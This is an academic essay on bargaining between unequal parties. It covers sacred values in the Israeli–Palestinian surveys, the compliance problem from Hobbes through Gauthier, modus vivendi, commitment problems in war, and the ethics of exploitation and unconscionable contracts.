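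Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, follow other psychologists in treating a sacred value as one with infinite utility. This doesn't solve the mathematical problem, because if keeping the shrine has infinite utility, then so does a 1 percent chance of keeping it, and the woman would have no reason to prefer a 99 percent chance. Nash's formula also couldn't select one settlement, because many would give the same infinite product.

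The parties can still look for a settlement without these numbers. Ord points out that we need only know how each view ranks the options to find one that both prefer to the status quo. If A puts X before everything else and B does the same with Y, giving X to A and Y to B satisfies both completely. But if both put X first and want opposite things, whatever improves A's chance of getting its way reduces B's, and no concession on Y can make up for the loss. At most they could agree to draw lots with the same odds as the fight, and so avoid the harm of fighting. Two absolute values can therefore coexist only if some arrangement satisfies both, whether people hold them calmly or fiercely.

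Observant Jews and Muslims could accept the Dutch agreement on religious slaughter without breaking their religious rule. The rule concerns the state of the animal when the slaughterer cuts its throat, and the agreement's 40-second limit applies only afterwards. But someone who believes that nobody may ever cut a conscious animal's throat could not have accepted any version of the deal.

Many absolute values are restrictions on what a person may do, which philosophers call *side constraints*. Ord argues that they still leave room for moral trade. A pacifist who will never carry a gun cannot agree to carry one in exchange for a better school, but can negotiate about schools, taxes and most other things. Similarly, a leader who would never sign away a piece of land may tolerate its loss for decades.

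An absolute value can also hurt the person who holds it. If B puts Y before everything else and A knows this, A can ask for X and all of B's savings in return for a slightly better chance of Y. B will consider this a good deal. A party with more ordinary preferences would refuse once A asked for too much.

Compromise can fail even when nobody holds an absolute value. Tomasik imagines someone who values resources by the square of their amount, so half is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. That person would rather take an even chance of getting everything than accept half for certain. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare, but they may be more common in disputes over holy places. Someone who thinks half of a divided city is worth far less than half as much as the whole has the same reason to gamble.

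### Money and symbolic concessions

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested whether people treat their values as absolute. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

All the participants opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed participants as *moral absolutists* if they also rejected any trade over the issue, however great the benefit to their people. Forty-six percent of settlers were absolutists about the Land of Israel, and 54 percent of students were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes. Around 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

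The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. A third considered a compromise alone, a third considered the same compromise with a material incentive, and a third considered it with a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group took part in two experiments, and the table gives the terms of one experiment for each group.

| Participants | Compromise | Material incentive | Symbolic concession |
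|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to their right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
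| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The symbolic concessions were meant to have no material effect. For example, the settlers' deal already excluded any return of refugees to Israel, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return would change nothing in practice.

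Material incentives made students and settlers who were not absolutists less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition to it. In the second experiment with settlers and with refugees, the researchers offered a life of peace and prosperity, free of violence from the other side, and this incentive also backfired.

Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among students, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three quarters. The participants did not seem to think the concessions made the deals more likely to work, so greater confidence in the outcome probably does not explain the change.

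These results don't show that absolutists would accept the deals. Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, and a person can be less angry about a proposal and still vote against it. No government had offered these terms. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction and make it easier to reach statistical significance. Even with these tests, the drop in settlers' average support for violence just missed the usual threshold, with a p-value of about 0.06. The researchers assigned the deals at random but couldn't do the same with people's values, so absolutists may have differed from the others in other ways. And each experiment included only one incentive, so we don't know whether a much larger sum would have worked.

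Scott Atran, one of the researchers, has since reported that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes him as saying that this happens even with values that initially had no religious content, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. These reports broaden the evidence but come from the same research team. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* offers some indirect support, finding that young Israeli Jews' support for violence depended more on a sense of justice than on whether violence would improve people's circumstances.

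In earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with American students, people often reacted with outrage to such trades but changed their commitments fairly easily. Some psychologists concluded that supposedly sacred values were only "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues responded by studying people who were involved in a real dispute. Their results cast doubt on the claim that everyone will give up a sacred value for enough money. The results are more compatible with the view that people will exchange one sacred value for another, which is also why Tomasik thinks compromise with such people is possible.

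People who refuse to sell a value may still accept a settlement. Ginges and colleagues quote examples from interviews in June 2006. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, said he had no objection in principle to a Palestinian state within roughly the 1967 borders. He also said that if Israel apologised for 1948, they could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Money could not replace the recognition or the apology they wanted, but both men described conditions for a deal. They may have been bargaining when they said so.

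Conventional advice is to leave sacred values until the end of a negotiation or to find a way around them. *Reframing sacred values* argues that negotiators who understand an opponent's sacred values may find openings for peace they would otherwise miss. This approach seems sensible but carries a risk for a weak party. The symbolic concession in the refugees' deals reduced anger while leaving the refugees unable to return to Israel. Recognition may matter to them as much as land does. But a stronger side gives up little by offering it, and a government that wanted to keep the land could offer an apology in place of better terms.

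### Who can afford to hold out

People can hold out for a value more easily when they have a good fallback. Tenbrunsel and colleagues tested this with 212 graduate business students, who negotiated an imaginary dispute between a logging company and a Native American tribe. The company had bought the right to harvest 100,000 sugar pines on land the tribe held sacred. The issues included how many of the four groves the company would cut, how it would cut them, and how many educational facilities it would sponsor.

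*Conflict Management*, from the Program on Negotiation, describes a study in which some pairs of negotiators were encouraged to think about their principles beforehand. When both sides had strong alternatives to an agreement, focusing on sacred issues led to more failed talks, worse joint results and lower opinions of the opponent, but it had no effect when their alternatives were weak. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that some sacred values are "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people refuse to compromise on them when they can do without a deal but trade them when they need one.

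The label seems unfair to people with weak alternatives. Tenbrunsel and colleagues note that a poor alternative may threaten a value more than a concession would. If the tribe expects to lose all four groves without a deal, it may give up one to save three, but this does not show that it would have sold the grove for money. A stronger party can easily mistake such a concession for proof that the value was never sacred. The experiment is also weak evidence of how firmly real believers hold out, since the students were playing parts and none had to live on the land afterwards.

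Refusing to compromise can help a moderately weak party but hurt a very weak one, as the two movements show. Suppose B refuses any deal that does not give it the whole of Y, and A believes it. Such a deal is worth 80 to A, so A will accept it as long as A's chance of winning a fight is below 80 percent. If that chance is 75 percent, the ordinary Nash solution would give A about 84 and B about 56, while B's refusal changes this to 80 and 70. If it is 90 percent, A would rather fight, and B's expected value falls from 22.5 under the Nash solution to 10.

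Refusing to compromise sometimes wins concessions, so a party may call an ordinary preference sacred in order to get more. The other side then has reason to doubt everyone who makes such a claim, including people who mean it. If one side wrongly assumes the other is bluffing, it may insist on a concession the other will never make, and both lose a deal they could have made.

A party may also hold out because it expects to become stronger. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering should not settle early for too little, since it is small now but could grow. He compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Holding out is risky, though. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was below that. A movement whose members can live comfortably while they wait can take this risk much more easily than a family that needs somewhere to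 live.

Some people refuse to compromise even when refusing causes great suffering. Ben Israel took Hamas's refusal to recognise Israel as evidence of a core value, because its government had endured an international boycott rather than do so. Its employees had gone unpaid and its people hungry. The leaders who refused risked assassination, but their choice also harmed many people who had no say in it.

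## Whether a compromise based on self-interest lasts

Suppose the two farmers settle on 65 units for A and 35 for B under their water rule, and that a farmer who secretly takes extra water gains 10 units that year while the other loses 30. Each then has a reason to break the rule. If both do, it collapses and they get their fallbacks of 40 for A and 10 for B.

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
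|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | A 65, B 35 | A 35, B 45 |
| A breaks the rule | A 75, B 5 | A 40, B 10 |

A does better by breaking the rule whatever B does. She gets 75 instead of 65 if he keeps it, and 40 instead of 35 if he breaks it. B has the same incentive, so two self-interested farmers will both cheat and lose a surplus of 50 that they both wanted. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It creates the *compliance problem* for contractarians, in which a person may have good reason to accept a rule but no reason to obey it afterwards.

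### Hobbes and the Foole

Hobbes gives the case for cheating to a character he calls the Foole in "Of Other Laws of Nature," a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651; Standard Ebooks edition). The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one is unjust. He asks whether injustice might still be reasonable when it benefits a man, especially when he gains so much that he can afterwards ignore everyone else's power. One example is an heir who kills his father for the crown.

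Hobbes's case for keeping agreements applies only when the other party has already performed or a government can force performance. Without either, he thought, there is no valid covenant to break. He argued that nobody survives a war of all against all without allies, and that allies will accept a known promise-breaker only by mistake. He may get lucky, but he cannot reasonably count on that mistake. A usurper cannot reasonably expect to succeed either, and if he does, he teaches others to do the same to him.

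This is a decent argument for keeping faith with allies, but it has less force against a cheat who is never caught or who already has all the allies she needs. If A's other neighbours don't care how she treats B, she loses only B's cooperation by cheating him. The Foole's argument is strongest for someone powerful enough to ignore others, and this is also the person a weak party has most reason to fear.

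Hobbes also wanted a power "to compel men equally to the performance of their covenants". A fine of more than 10 units would be enough to compel the farmers. But a government that imposes fines also makes promises, and in the Dutch agreement on religious slaughter the state exempted some of its own promises from arbitration.

### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying on the police. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever best serves her interests at the time. A *constrained maximiser* does her part in a fair and efficient arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs and she gains when everyone does. She acts like a straightforward maximiser with people who would cheat her.

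The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument with a prisoner's dilemma. Each person gets 2 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it, while someone who breaks it alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If people can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 2 each, and every other pairing gives both people 1, because nobody trusts a straightforward maximiser. Constrained maximisation then never does worse than straightforward maximisation and sometimes does better.

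People cannot see each other's dispositions that clearly, and Gauthier assumed only that they can do so better than chance. Suppose that constrained maximisers make up a fraction r of the population. Two who meet recognise each other with probability p, and otherwise they both play safe and get 1. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability q. On the payoffs above, a constrained maximiser can expect 1 + rp − (1 − r)q, and a straightforward one can expect 1 + 2rq. Constraint therefore pays only if

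p / q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population is honest, honest people must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them to do better than cheats. If only one person in ten is honest, the ratio has to exceed eleven. If honest people recognise each other 80 percent of the time, cheats could fool them no more than about 27 percent of the time in the first population and 7 percent in the second. So a few honest people among many cheats would have to be very good judges of character, and it is hard to see how honesty would get started.

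The condition may also be harder for weak parties to meet. A villager can probably judge a neighbour's character, but she has much less chance of judging a ministry or a large company. A constrained maximiser restrains herself only towards people whose cooperation benefits her, so people who contribute nothing remain unprotected. Gauthier does limit compliance to fair terms, and argues that coerced bargains are unstable.

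Jean Hampton, a philosopher who wrote on Hobbes, doubted that people who need a contract could keep one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her dilemma. If greed and fear cause the war of all against all, people will still be greedy and afraid after they agree. If the cause is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, that reasoning applies equally to keeping the contract. Gauthier's reply has to be that people can change how they reason between making the agreement and being tempted to break it. Hampton thought this unlikely for people who value others only for what cooperation yields. She believed they would first need some natural inclination to morality. She still agreed with Gauthier that morality should answer to self-interest, by limiting how much anyone must sacrifice.

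Even if people can acquire the disposition, acting on it may not be rational. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises Gauthier's argument that it is rational to acquire the disposition because of the cooperation it makes possible, and that once someone has it, it is rational to act on it. According to Darwall (2022), Gauthier concludes that constrained maximisation is the correct theory of rational conduct, not just a useful theory to believe. But suppose B has already kept the rule this year and will never deal with A again. A gets 75 by cheating and 65 by not cheating, and she already has the benefits of having seemed trustworthy.

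The second step also wrongly implies that it can be rational to carry out a threat that has failed. A might profit from being the sort of person who always carries out her threats, since her neighbours would give way to her. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, then it is rational for her to dig her ditch even after the threat has failed, when digging can only harm her. Derek Parfit thought that in such cases it can be rational to make oneself irrational. That seems right, and it leaves unanswered the Foole's question of why he should keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it.

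Some game theorists object more strongly that a rational player who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma contradicts the definition of the payoffs. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, rejects this. He treats payoffs as a record of what a person would choose when no other rational agent is involved, so they do not settle by definition what she should do in a game. He also offers Gauthier a different defence, because he thinks constrained maximisation is a version of "team reasoning", in which each player asks "What should we do?" His example is two footballers who cannot communicate and have an 11 percent chance of scoring if both go right, a 10 percent chance if both go left and none otherwise. Each can find a reason to go right by asking what they should do together, but not by guessing what the other will do, since the other is guessing too. However,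 the footballers share a goal and A and B do not, so this defence still needs a reason for A to think of herself and B as a team when she could have 75.

Gauthier later stopped trying to start from ordinary self-interested choice. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation* quotes him calling the orthodox theory "mistaken". In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argues that the rational outcome is one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, and that people should cooperate to reach it on terms set by a social contract. This solves the compliance problem mostly by building compliance into the meaning of "rational", so the Foole can reply that he never wanted to be rational in that sense.

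### Dealing with the same people every year

Repeated dealings give the Foole a reason he already accepts, self-interest, to keep his agreements. If A cheats this year, B can refuse to cooperate from next year on. The *folk theorem* is a family of results in game theory about what this makes possible. Roughly, if people expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force on them.

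Suppose each farmer values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now, and that after one breach neither ever keeps the rule again. Losing one unit a year for ever, starting next year, is then as bad as losing 9 today. Cheating brings a one-time gain of 10, so neither will cheat as long as the agreement is worth at least 1.2 units a year to each of them. A split of 65 and 35 easily meets this condition. Splits of 45 and 55, 85 and 15, and even 88 and 12 also meet it, so the threat of losing the agreement deters B from cheating with a share of 12 just as it would with 55.

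Poverty gives B a little protection here. If he is so poor that he values a unit next year at only half a unit now, he will cheat unless the agreement brings him at least 10 a year above his fallback. A then has a selfish reason to let him have 20, unless a guard on the sluice would cost her less.

Repetition can also support arrangements that leave B worse off than no agreement. Suppose there is no rule about water, and A demands 8 units a year from B, which leaves her with 48 and him with 2. If he refuses, she digs the ditch, which again costs her 5 and him 25 that year. If they dealt with each other for only one year, he might not believe she would dig it. But suppose both know that he will stop paying for good if she ever lets a refusal pass. She would then spend 5 on the ditch to protect future payments worth 72 to her today. B would save 8 but lose 25 by refusing, so he pays every year,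 and an observer would see a stable custom with no fighting.

The same holds for whole communities. Robert Sugden described a strategy under which people keep agreements with the innocent and cheat the guilty, meaning anyone who has cheated an innocent partner before. If enough people follow it, everyone has a reason to stay innocent. But a community could also treat everybody born in one district as guilty. Under the symmetrical payoffs, people from that district would get 1 from every encounter while the others got 2 from each other, and nobody could do better by changing only their own behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's willingness to police norms could make any norm stable, including a kind one. For example, Peter Vanderschraaf has devised a repeated game in which the able support the vulnerable. Because unfair norms can last too, the fact that an arrangement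 has lasted is no evidence that it protects anyone.

For reputation to deter cheating, people must also know who cheated whom, which becomes difficult as a community grows. The problem is worse when some people's testimony counts for less. If nobody believes a person's complaints, others can cheat him without damaging their own reputations.

### Rawls and Gray on modus vivendi

Rawls thought that a compromise based on self-interest was too fragile to support a just society. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he called such a compromise a modus vivendi and compared it to a treaty between two states that would each pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. His main example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. They accepted toleration only because neither could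 win, and either side would have ended it after becoming dominant.

John Rawls wanted an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles for moral reasons found in their own views. A Catholic might support toleration because she believes God wants faith to be free, and an atheist might support it because she values autonomy. Neither then has a reason to abandon toleration when her side grows. The practical test is whether people would keep the terms after gaining the power to change them.

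The farmers' example suggests a small amendment to Rawls's worry, since a modus vivendi can survive a shift in power if the parties renegotiate. When A acquires a threat, A's share rises from 65 to 75, B's falls from 35 to 25, and the peace continues. The danger to B may therefore be a long series of adjustments that each leave him slightly worse off.

John Gray defended modus vivendi in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He argued that there are many good ways to live, that some of them conflict, and that reason does not rank them. People who disagree this deeply often share no principles of justice, and even when they agree on a list of rights, they disagree about what to do when two rights conflict. Almost all of them still have an interest in peace. On this view, Rawls compares a modus vivendi with agreement on principles of justice, which many divided societies cannot reach, when the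 realistic alternative is conflict.

Gray has a strong point about what agreement is achievable, since it would be optimistic to expect the two sides of the Dutch dispute to agree on the moral status of animals. Peace is also often most valuable to the weak, who have fewer means to flee a war or rebuild after one. Rawls allowed that a modus vivendi can turn into something better, as people who first tolerate each other from necessity come to value the arrangement.

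Gray holds that some evils, such as slavery and genocide, make a regime illegitimate even if it keeps the peace. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the balance of power. If the stronger side rejects it, Gray has to appeal to a shared moral minimum, which brings his position closer to Rawls's.

### Promises that a rising party cannot make

The prospect of a shift in power can also wreck an agreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon argues that because war is destructive, there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One of his explanations for why they fight anyway is that a side may be unable to commit itself to such a settlement.

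Suppose two movements contest control of a country worth 100 a year. If they fought today, A would have a 70 percent chance of winning. But B is growing, and from next year B would have a 70 percent chance. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the country's value, and the winner would keep the rest for ever. If both movements value income next year at 0.9 of the same income this year, the country is worth 1,000 at peace, and fighting now is worth 560 to A and 240 to B. A permanent division of 65 a year for A and 35 for B would be worth 650 and 350, so both would prefer it to fighting now.

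B cannot credibly promise to keep the compromise. From next year, war would be worth the equivalent of 56 a year to B, so B will accept nothing less, and A can expect at most 44. Even if B lets A have everything this year, A gets 100 now and later payments worth 396 today. The total, 496, is less than A would get by attacking at once.

A and B understand each other, and B need not be greedy or secretly hostile. B has no reason to accept 35 once it can get 56, and A knows this. Fearon points out that the declining side may fight because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it has no fear of being attacked. Repeated dealings don't always help either. Two gunslingers might both prefer peace to a gunfight, but if each would most like to shoot the other in the back, threatening to stop cooperating tomorrow won't deter either of them, because the victim would not be alive to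 carry out the threat.

Under the general condition in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 200. B could secure 240 by fighting now and 560 by fighting next year, which is worth 504 today. The shift is therefore 264, which exceeds the surplus, so A fights. If B's chance of winning rose only to 60 percent, the shift would be 192 and A would settle. A would also have no reason to attack if B's chance rose by 10 points a year over four years, although B would end up as strong as in the original example.

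This is dangerous for a group that is weak now and expects to improve its position quickly, because its prospects give others a reason to crush it and its promises cannot keep it safe. Fearon notes that a rising state may therefore want to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. For a growing minority, that could mean accepting limits on its political power to be left alone.

A weak party that is losing ground has a different problem. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that if each small concession of territory changes the odds of victory only slightly, the two sides never fight. The stronger side makes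 a series of demands, each just small enough that conceding is no worse for the weaker side than fighting. War comes when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. In Powell's version, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the odds must jump by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Below that, the weak party may get peace by giving up its territory piece by piece.

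It is unclear how often this mechanism causes wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he doubts that the preventive motive alone produced the war of 1914. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes Debs and Monteiro's objection that a state can deter its rival from making military investments if it can see them and they take time to add to the rival's strength. Such wars, they argue, therefore require some uncertainty about who is arming. The objection seems less relevant to a group that grows stronger through births or migration, since such a group makes no investment that a threat could deter.

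An enforcer whom the rising party cannot later overrule would solve the problem. In the example, a court that could hold B to 35 a year would leave A better off than war by 90 and B by 110. A majority that expects to become a minority therefore has a selfish reason to create strong courts and minority rights while it still can, and today's minority would benefit too. A majority that expects to keep growing has no such reason, though its weak neighbours need the guarantee most.

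The commitment problem arises inside states as well as between them. One of Powell's examples is that one Congress cannot bind another. The Dutch agreement has the same weakness, because the senators who dropped the ban could not commit a later parliament to leave religious slaughter alone.

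## Whether mutual benefit makes an unequal deal fair

Two parties can both have good reason to keep an agreement that gives one of them far more than the other. A defender of such agreements can also argue that, because both gain, neither can complain of unfairness. Philosophers have examined this defence most carefully in work on *exploitation*, which most of them define as taking unfair advantage of someone.

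### The non-worseness claim

Suppose a boat owner sheltering from a storm sees a man clinging to a wreck. The trip is dangerous enough that nobody would blame her for staying where she is, though she would make it for $5,000. She calls out a price of $100,000, and he accepts. Her defence has four premises:

- She has a right to refuse to go.
- The deal benefits both of them, and both consent to it.
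- Nobody else loses by it.
- A deal with these features cannot be morally worse than no deal.

Since it would not have been wrong to stay in shelter, it was not wrong to go for $100,000.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer named the last premise the *non-worseness claim*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), he doubted it, as do most people who write about exploitation. Guzmán and Munger give it more weight in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange* (2019). They think a theory of just exchange must balance it against the concern that exchanges be truly voluntary.

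The claim is most persuasive in commerce. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski gives the example of people who sell generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. If they had stayed at home, nobody would have blamed them, but their customers would have had no generators. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, imagines two electronics firms, one that uses Chinese sweatshops and one that uses automated factories in California. People condemn the first and praise the second, although only the first benefits poor Chinese workers.

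### Coercion, exploitation and hard bargaining

The boat owner's right to refuse depends on the storm. On a calm lake, where she could pull the man out at no risk, most people would think she had a duty to rescue him. She would then be threatening to withhold something she owed him, which is coercion on many accounts. The non-worseness claim could not excuse her, because leaving him there would also have been wrong.

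Zwolinski thinks it is exploitative to rescue a traveller from the desert in exchange for everything she owns, even if she got lost through her own poor planning. He can consistently defend sweatshops as well if he thinks that nobody may abandon the traveller but a firm may decline to open a factory. On that view, most unequal bargains are more like the rescue in the storm than the rescue on the calm lake.

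The Dutch agreement on religious slaughter raises the same issue. If the state had no right to ban the practice, it was demanding concessions from people in return for leaving them alone. A 2024 European Court of Human Rights ruling suggests that it did have that right, at least in law.

One person coerces another by threatening to leave him worse off than he has a right to be if he refuses. Farmer A does this when she threatens to drain B's land with her ditch. The owner in the storm threatens only what she has a right to do, so she does not coerce the man, but she exploits him if her terms are unfair. Hard bargaining means pressing for good terms without coercing or exploiting the other person. For example, a sandwich seller may profit from a customer who has forgotten his lunch, even though hunger makes him willing to pay more.

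If the farmers reach a 65–35 split without the ditch, it is at worst exploitation. We need a standard of fair terms to decide whether it is exploitation or only hard bargaining.

### What would make the price unfair

Dividing the surplus equally, an obvious standard, gives a strange result for the rescue. If the man values his life at $1 million, the rescue creates a surplus of $995,000, and at a price of $100,000 he keeps about 90 percent of it. The Nash solution would set the price at just over $500,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a hiker who pays $1,000 for water in the desert. By this standard the hiker exploits the seller, because the hiker gets nearly all the gain.

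Wertheimer proposed a different standard, the price goods would fetch in a competitive market where nobody could take advantage of another's special vulnerability. If several boats had been sheltering nearby, their owners would have bid the price down towards $5,000, so $100,000 is unfair. John Locke reasoned similarly in 1661. He thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. But he saw nothing unjust in selling corn for more in a town close to famine than in a town with plenty, so long as the buyers could afford it. He argued that merchants needed good markets to cover their losses in bad ones.

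Wertheimer's competitive standard therefore protects someone who is cut off from a market, but not someone who has access to one and is still poor. If thousands of people compete for a few factory jobs, the competitive wage may be barely enough to live on. Defenders of sweatshops can accept the standard and say that the factories already meet it.

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder ask instead whether the weaker party gains enough to meet basic needs. This test suits wages better than most other prices, since nobody thinks the buyer of a single apple must pay enough to meet the seller's basic needs. Two very poor people can also trade fairly even when neither can meet the other's needs. The proposal is like a minimum standard, and it may work better as a duty on a whole society than as a test of each sale.

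Some philosophers think something other than an unfair price makes exploitation wrong. Nicholas Vrousalis thinks that exploiters enrich themselves by dominating others, which they can do even on fair terms. Richard Arneson replies that selling a hungry man a sandwich also uses his vulnerability, but seems wrong only if the price is unfair. Ferguson argues in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* that the common view that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair cannot be sustained. Philosophers agree much more about which cases are exploitative than about why they are.

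### Whether a right to refuse includes a right to set the terms

Whether the deal benefits the man in the storm depends on what we compare it with. He is $900,000 better off than if nobody had come, but $95,000 worse off than if the owner had charged $5,000, which was enough for her to be willing to make the trip. The defence uses only the first comparison. But the owner could have gone for $5,000 instead of extorting him or staying in shelter, and the man can reasonably ask why she did not.

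A weaker party who consents to a deal can still object that it is unfair. His consent is valid in one sense, as is that of a patient who agrees to surgery because she would otherwise die. Consent under such pressure is good evidence that the deal is better for him than no deal, but poor evidence that its terms are fair, because he would have accepted almost any terms.

Kates argues that a right to refuse a deal does not include a right to set its terms. If A bakes a cake alone and offers B a slice, B cannot complain that it is small. But if A supplies the oven and ingredients, B supplies the skill, and they bake the cake together, it belongs to both of them. A was free to choose another baker, but he cannot decide alone how much B gets. A may say that there would have been no cake without his oven, but the same is true of B's skill.

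Kates thinks sweatshops resemble the second case. He thinks defenders of the non-worseness claim are wrong to describe wages as help from the firm, as though the firm had baked alone. Zwolinski and the economist Benjamin Powell, for example, ask why a firm that gives some help should have to give more when firms that give none do nothing wrong.

The argument fits the farmers well. Neither can produce any of the surplus of 50 alone, so B has a claim to part of it no matter how easily A could live without him. The argument doesn't settle the size of his share, because the cake example shows only that both have a claim. It fits the rescue less well, because the man on the wreck contributes only his need and his money. Someone who contributed nothing would get nothing under this argument.

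Rejecting the non-worseness claim also creates a problem, which Benjamin Ferguson sets out in *The Paradox of Exploitation*. It arises from three assumptions: unfair deals are impermissible, a deal that benefits both sides is better than no deal even when it is unfair, and permissible conduct is always better than impermissible conduct. Staying in shelter is then worse than an unfair rescue. Since the unfair rescue is impermissible, staying in shelter must be impermissible too. By the same reasoning, people would have a duty to make every mutually beneficial deal open to them. Ferguson avoids this conclusion by weakening the non-worseness condition so that concern for fairness comes second to concern for the welfare of the person at risk.

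That order of priority seems right. The man on the wreck would much rather pay too much than drown, and it would be perverse to tell the owner to stay in shelter unless she will charge a fair price. But it could still be wrong for her to keep the money, even though an extortionate rescue is better than none.

The remaining premise, that nobody else loses, is empirical and may or may not hold. High fees may bring more rescuers out in storms, but they may also lead shipowners to spend more on safety equipment, which is wasteful if rescuers could reduce the danger more cheaply.

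### Disadvantages that come from injustice

The analysis so far ignores why the weaker party is weak. Suppose A's grandfather seized some of B's family's land, and that without the seizure each farmer would earn 25 alone and they would divide the 100 equally. When A gets 65 and B gets 35, A gains 15 units from the theft, although she stole nothing and threatened nobody.

Hillel Steiner would call this exploitation. On his account, A exploits B when an earlier injustice gives A more from a deal, and B less, than each would otherwise have got. John Roemer asks instead whether a group would do better by leaving society with an equal share of its property. B would earn 25 on an equal share of the land and gets 35 by staying, so on this test A would exploit him only if he got less than 25. Steiner's test is much stricter here because it compares B's income with what he would get if the land were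 restored and the two still cooperated.

Zwolinski objects that a past injustice is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. The badly prepared traveller in the desert has suffered no injustice, but a rescuer can still exploit her. And if an arsonist burns down someone's house, a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild it profits from the crime without exploiting the victim. The builder example is a good objection to any view that profiting from injustice is always wrong. It is a weaker objection to Steiner, since the builder charges what he would charge anyone.

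If rescuers must always charge a fair price, travellers have less reason to prepare properly, and rescuers bear part of the cost of poor preparation. One compromise lets rescuers charge more, up to a limit, when a traveller is responsible for her own predicament.

Unequal deals are more troubling when the injustice is widespread and the stronger party did not cause it. Stone (2024), in *The Inequality of Bargaining Power Principle*, observes that a seller can charge higher prices to women and members of disadvantaged racial groups partly because other sellers would do the same. Discrimination by others has worsened these customers' alternatives. Each customer would still rather buy than go without, so the non-worseness claim would excuse every seller.

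Stone argues that when society has failed to correct injustice on this scale, private individuals may not ignore it when they make a deal. People often assume the matter can be left to governments, and she agrees that society as a whole bears the main responsibility. But she thinks a contract is morally valid only if it expresses a plausible view, shared by both parties, of what justice between them requires. This standard is demanding, although where neither party is clearly richer or poorer than justice allows, she thinks both may usually pursue their own interests as long as the price is reasonably fair.

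### Unconscionability and mandatory terms

Courts refuse to enforce some bargains that benefited both sides. *Duress* lets a person escape a contract if the other party obtained it by a wrongful threat that left no reasonable alternative. *Unconscionability* can apply even without a threat. Under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, unequal bargaining power alone does not make a contract unconscionable. But when the inequality is gross and the terms unreasonably favour the stronger party, a court may conclude that the weaker party had no meaningful choice.

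The law of salvage deals with extortionate rescues. In *Post v. Jones* (1857), the United States Supreme Court said that a rescuer at sea may not "avail himself of the calamities of others to drive a bargain". A court can set aside the agreed price and make its own award, which it may reduce if the rescuer behaved badly. This addresses the non-worseness claim because the endangered crew can agree to anything that will get them rescued, the rescuer still gets paid, and a judge corrects the price afterward.

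Rules against using a momentary advantage can also hurt people who are usually weak. In *Alaska Packers Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen who briefly had more bargaining power than their employer went on strike and won a promise of higher pay, but the court refused to enforce it. Stone questions this result if the original wage resulted from injustice, since the higher wage may have been closer to what the employer owed.

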